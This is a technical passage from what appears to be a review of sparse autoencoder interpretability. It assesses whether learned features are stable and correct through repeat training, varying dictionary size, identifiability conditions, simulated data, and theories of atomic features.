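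A group of features can resemble a triangle even if each feature responds to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tests whether the simplex coordinates predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Levinson runs the test with 50 tokens for each group, once on inputs near the corners and once on inputs in the interior. The table gives the share of tokens for which the coordinates did better.

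| Group | Features | Near the corners | In the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 512_229 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 768_596 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Eight other groups | 4 to 26 | at most 0.20 | at most 0.16 |
| Three random controls | 17, 47 and 51 | at most 0.22 | 0.00 |

The first five groups pass at least one of the two tests by Levinson's statistical criterion. No control passes either test in these rows, although the caption of Levinson's table mentions one that does.

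Levinson treats the contrast between five passing real groups and zero passing controls as the central result, but three controls are too few to be strong evidence. If five of the 16 groups, controls included, were chosen at random to pass, all three controls would fail 29% of the time. The controls that remained after screening also tend to have more features than the real groups, which makes their best single feature more likely to win the comparison.

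The test also favors the simplex, because a position in a triangle consists of two free numbers, while a single feature supplies one. Any two features with different useful information could therefore beat the best single feature, whether or not they encode probabilities. A comparison with the best pair of features would be fairer. Passing the current test shows that the information is spread over more than one feature.

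Steering doesn't separate the real groups from the controls. Eight real groups had corners with descriptions clear enough to test, and Levinson measured how often steering toward a corner produced text that matched its description. The real groups scored between 0.118 and 0.419, while the controls scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. Only group 768_596 scored higher than every control.

It is also the only group that passed a prediction test and had a steering score. Its corners seem to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. However, a language model could hardly identify the second-person corner from its examples, and the steering effect is mainly between the other two. A single direction can represent the line between two corners, so even the best candidate gives little evidence of a triangle. In the interior, where a real mixture of probabilities should matter most, the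 group's coordinates did worse than the best single feature.

Group 512_181 has the strongest predictions, but its corners have no consistent meaning, and it didn't qualify for steering. Levinson suggests the group may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of tracking one hidden variable.

Before the search, Levinson tried the method on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes with known beliefs. The method found a separate group of features for each process, and the groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. So the method can at least partly find beliefs that exist. But these figures come from the best of many settings, and for Gemma there are no known beliefs to use in choosing a setting. Levinson concludes that the next step is to build sets of text in which people can check the hidden variable's value.

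## Checking whether a learned feature is stable and correct

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so an analyst can't compare a learned feature with the right answer. The analyst can check it indirectly in four ways. The easiest is to train the autoencoder again. The analyst can then test the conditions of an identifiability theorem, try the method on data with known concepts, and test the predictions of theories about when single features match concepts.

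### Repeat the training

Two runs list their features in different orders, so the analyst first has to pair them up. The usual method finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine between paired directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used it to compare autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. (Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15.)

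Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training raised the fraction.

A good description doesn't show that a feature is stable, though shared features had better descriptions on average. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to something unrelated, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

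Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report better results, with an average cosine of 0.80 between runs for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M. However, they used half as many features, chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, and averaged the cosines instead of counting those above a threshold. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU even at equal sparsity, while Song and colleagues found it among the most stable autoencoders. Because these findings conflict, measuring stability for the dictionary in use is safer than relying on a published ranking.

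The average can also hide large differences between features. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while those active on more than 26,700 tokens per million averaged 0.96. An analyst who relies on a rare feature should report that feature's own score.

### Change the dictionary's size

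The analyst chooses the number of features, so it helps to check how much the results depend on that choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so they captured information that it lacked. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, squared error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one.

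Other features in large dictionaries combine simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary could have six features, with two active for each colored shape, or nine features, with one active for each combination. The sparsity penalty favors the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so this decomposition is approximate.

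A feature's absence from a smaller dictionary is weak evidence against it, because a smaller dictionary can hold fewer features. If a feature splits into several in a larger dictionary, the original may have been a mixture, or the larger dictionary may have learned combinations of features. A feature that appears at every larger size at least doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of size.

### Compare the sets of active features

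Two training runs can learn similar dictionaries and still represent the same input with different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen even when the dictionaries are identical. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another encoder that reconstructs the activation vectors equally well but turns on different features for some inputs.

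They tried three changes to the TopK autoencoder. AbsTopK, a design from earlier work, lets features take negative values, so a dictionary doesn't need two opposite directions for one concept. Their own iSAE adds a penalty when features with similar directions are likely to be active together. The multistep version of iSAE also refines the active features in five steps instead of choosing them in one. The table gives the average cosine between paired directions and the overlap of the active sets, which is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

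| Autoencoder | Simulated data: directions | Simulated data: active sets | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Multistep iSAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With 40 active features per input, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 match. With AbsTopK, about 31 match. The multistep version is nearly perfect on simulated data but has the least stable active sets on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect a training problem, because it also has the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia. On an image model, the plain iSAE had the most stable active sets, with an overlap of 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK. The simulated data put TopK at a disadvantage because concept values could be negative, which requires TopK to use two features per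 concept.

The simulation also shows that the instability comes from the encoder, which chose the wrong features even though the dictionaries were good enough. When Nelson and colleagues kept the AbsTopK dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a separate search algorithm, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, keep the autoencoder fixed and change the input slightly. In each of 200 sequences, they start with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and add up to five adjectives, one at a time. After each addition, they count how many of the features originally active on the noun are no longer active. If active features worked like a list of properties, adding "yellow" would add features for the color and leave those for the shovel in place.

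In a simulation with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders came close to this. In language models, Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much people think the concept changes and how much the active set changes. A TopK autoencoder can't pass this test because its number of active features is fixed. If "yellow" switches on five new features, five others have to switch off.

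The network itself may represent a noun differently after an adjective, so a lost feature isn't necessarily an autoencoder error. Bolik and colleagues also check whether the feature was active in earlier layers, and whether its reading fell to about zero or became strongly negative.

### What agreement between runs can show

If the data and the training method determined the features, every run would find the same ones, up to harmless changes. When runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Suppose two learned directions each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true direction. Each is then within about 18 degrees of it, so the two are at most about 36 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.80. Paired features with a lower cosine can't both be that accurate. But a feature that appears in only one run may still track a real concept that the other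 run missed.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a feature is correct, because all the runs can learn the same wrong feature. Principal component analysis finds the same directions every time, whether or not they match any concepts. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and always occur together with equal strength. Every run will then find the diagonal between them, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each true direction. This would still count as a match under the usual threshold of 0.7.

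The runs also share their assumptions about how concepts produce activations. Squires and Ravikumar's one-sided and exact models produce the same data, so runs that all assume exact mixing could agree on the exact model even if the data came from the one-sided model.

Finally, runs that seem independent may share a random seed. DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between features in different layers of that collection may partly reflect this shared start.

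### Test the theorem's conditions

The identifiability theorem for sparse dictionaries requires a spark above 2s, where s is the largest number of features active at once. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because there are too many sets of columns to check. A cheaper test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns:

spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

To see why, suppose that q columns of unit length are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Take the inner product of this sum with the column that has the largest weight. That column contributes its own weight, and each of the other q − 1 columns contributes at most μ times the largest weight. The total can be zero only if (q − 1)μ is at least 1, which gives q ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

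Even a perfect dictionary can't make the coherence as small as we like. With d columns in p dimensions, where d is larger than p, μ is at least

√((d − p)/(p(d − 1))).

Levinson's dictionary for Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 columns in 3,584 dimensions, so its coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, is at least 0.0148. At that minimum, the lower bound on the spark is 1 + 67.7 = 68.7. The spark must be greater than 2s, where s is the number of active features, so the test can certify at most 34 active features. A single pair of columns with cosine 0.9 lowers the bound to 2.1. Since the spark is a whole number, it is then at least 3, which certifies only one active feature.

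Real autoencoders often have more active features than the coherence test could certify even in the ideal case. One that Leask and colleagues used has 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, with 43 active on average. For a dictionary of that size, the test could certify at most 26 active features.

A dictionary that fails the coherence test may still be identifiable. Suppose we draw 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions and then move one of them at random until its cosine with another is 0.9. With probability one, any 3,584 of the directions are still linearly independent. The spark is therefore 3,585, which is enough for 1,792 active features.

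A high spark isn't reassuring when reconstruction is imperfect, though. Suppose 40 perpendicular features contribute equally to an activation vector. Replacing one of them with another feature at cosine 0.9 adds an error of only 0.5% of the vector's squared length. The TopK autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues already has an error of about 17% on Pythia, so reconstruction error only weakly favors the right feature.

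Nelson and colleagues therefore test the 80 features to which the encoder gives the largest readings on each input. They add up the squared cosines between each feature and the other 79, and average the results. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score 79/768, or about 0.10. On Pythia, TopK scores 0.18 and iSAE 0.11, so the typical set is not far from random. But their theorem requires a limit on every relevant set, not just a good average. It also requires a low reconstruction error and varied combinations of concepts.

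The requirement to cover many combinations of concepts is also hard to meet. For 16,384 features with only two active at a time, the version of the theorem that Song and colleagues cite assumes 3.6 × 10¹⁶ activation vectors, but they trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem therefore can't by itself explain the agreement on Pythia. It also assumes more data than is necessary. In their smallest simulation it would call for 940,800 vectors, but TopK recovered the dictionary well from 50,000.

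A dictionary that meets all the conditions is unique if the model behind the theorem is right. If the conditions fail or nobody can check them, the analyst needs other evidence.

### Use data with known concepts

With simulated data, an analyst can compare learned features with the true ones. Song and colleagues draw a random dictionary, switch on a few concepts at a time, and add up the corresponding columns. The table gives the average cosine between paired directions for their TopK autoencoders.

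| True concepts | Learned features | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the dictionary recovers the true concepts well even though the runs often disagree. The comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 of the 160 features, while the comparison between runs uses all of them. A low score for a whole dictionary may therefore come from surplus features, and doesn't mean the stable ones are wrong.

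A standard ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63 in the first simulation. That simulation has only eight dimensions, where the best match among 16 random directions typically has a cosine of almost 0.7, although requiring one-to-one pairs lowers the average. So the score of 0.63 may be little better than chance. Any test of this kind should include the score of a random dictionary for comparison.

Song and colleagues also made some concepts more common than others. They divided 800 concepts into ten equal groups, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. An autoencoder with 80 features learned about 2.6 times as many features for a group that was twice as common. By their fitted formula, the most common group gets about 38 features and the rarest group gets one or two. This helps explain why rare features are less stable on Pythia.

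In the simulations by Song and colleagues and by Nelson and colleagues, the concepts vary at random but then determine the activation vector exactly, so stochastic mixing needs a different test. Jerpelea's planted text comes closer because its hidden state changes only the probabilities of the words, but the read-out used the whole activation vector rather than a single learned feature.

In a simple test, the analyst would add known noise to the simulated activation vectors and calculate the exact posterior probability of each concept. The analyst could then convert a feature's readings into probabilities and compare them with these posteriors. Of the inputs where the feature implies a probability of 30%, about 30% should have the concept. A method could recover every direction and still fail this test, because a direction alone doesn't determine the concept's probability on a given input.

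Failure on simulated data is strong evidence against a method if the data meet its assumptions. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, since the multistep iSAE did well on simulated data but had poor stability on Pythia.

### Test predictions about single features

Two theories from October 2026 describe when single features should match concepts. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn to classify inputs. It assumes that an unknown reversible function turns the concepts into inputs, and that the log-odds between any two labels are a linear function of the concepts. If a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are independent combinations of concepts that affect the labels, the best possible network encodes those combinations linearly. With fewer coordinates, the best encoding is generally nonlinear.

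A linear encoding can still mix several concepts in one coordinate. The theory gives two ways to avoid this. The first applies to the complete case, with one coordinate per concept. It requires concepts and activations to be nonnegative, and training to favor small activations with a fixed variance.

Suppose two independent concepts each have mean 1 and variance 1. A coordinate equal to one of them has an average square of 2. A coordinate equal to 0.71 times their sum has the same variance but an average square of 3. The pressure toward small activations therefore favors the unmixed coordinate. If negative activations were allowed, it would instead favor 0.71 times their difference, which has an average square of 1.

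The second case is the sparse one, where a layer can have fewer coordinates than there are concepts. A sparse decoder can still recover the concepts if only a few are active at a time and the spark condition holds. This would explain why sparse autoencoders can work.

Simulations supported both parts of the theory. In the sparse case, dictionary learning without labels reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true concepts when one concept was active at a time, and a lower correlation when more were active. The theorem guarantees that a unique solution exists, but an algorithm may not find it.

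Zhou and Klindt also predict that coordinates with a clear meaning should have closer counterparts in other networks. This held in all 12 comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly in language models. For neurons in two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was significant at the 5% level. Even the clear results are indirect evidence, because a coordinate that responds to any common, obvious property could be both easy to interpret and present in other networks.

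Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K concept directions with nonnegative weights, and that different sparse combinations give clearly different vectors. If every combination of K concepts occurs with enough variety, any smaller dictionary that describes all the vectors exactly must use at least twice as many features for some of them.

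Their main theorem concerns dictionaries too small to include every concept. Such a dictionary recovers the most common concepts first, if it has the right number of active features and no two concepts always occur together. It is certain to recover any concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts ranked beyond the dictionary's size. This guarantee is weak, because if frequencies fall with the square of the rank, a dictionary 16 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about four times as many concepts.

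They tested three predictions on two text embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

- **Features should persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger one.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** They shared between 26% and 59%, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.
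- **Large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features.** A feature for words starting with "a" covered 96% of those starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% at 2,048 features and 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when smaller dictionaries had as many active features as the largest, so it may come from too few active features.

The first result is compatible with that of Leask and colleagues because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's features and still consist largely of new ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg asked how many of the smaller dictionary's features survive, whereas Leask and colleagues asked how many in the larger one are new.

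The results fit the theory but don't rule out alternatives, since any method that reliably finds common patterns might keep many of them as its dictionary grows. They also come from embedding models, not from the inner layers of a text generator. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared the two models' largest dictionaries, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7. If all networks use the same basic concepts, these dictionaries capture only a small part of the overlap.

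Under the theory, a feature that tracks a common concept should persist across sizes and data sets. A feature that does not persist may still track a rare concept. Both theories assume that concepts determine the activations exactly, so we cannot use either to tell whether a persistent feature gives the right probability.

### When unstable features are still useful

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency across training runs as a basic requirement. Without it, others can't reproduce an explanation, and researchers have to interpret the features again after every run. They accept that a single run is useful for exploration, but want evidence of stability before anyone makes claims about causes or safety.

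*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be less strict when the goal is to find new hypotheses. Suppose a learned feature suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks. The researcher can label headlines as surprising or not and test whether the surprising ones get more clicks. This test doesn't use the feature, so the feature's errors don't affect the result. Those errors would matter if the researcher used the feature to detect surprise or to steer a model.

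Their argument concerns unreliable features in general, including those that change between runs. The test needs new data because, even if none of 16,384 features were related to clicks, about 820 would pass at the 5% level by chance.

For detection and steering, Song and colleagues have the stronger case. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, recommends reporting how stable the features are across random seeds and presenting them as one valid approximate decomposition, not the true one. It also recommends testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether other concepts stay unaffected. A feature can fail the removal test because other features express the same concept.

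Follow-up tests can reject a false hypothesis, but they can't reveal a true one that the autoencoder missed. Training several autoencoders gives a longer list of candidate features, since about a third of the features in Paulo and Belrose's experiments appeared in only one run. An audit for harmful behavior should therefore combine several runs, and even then a missing feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.
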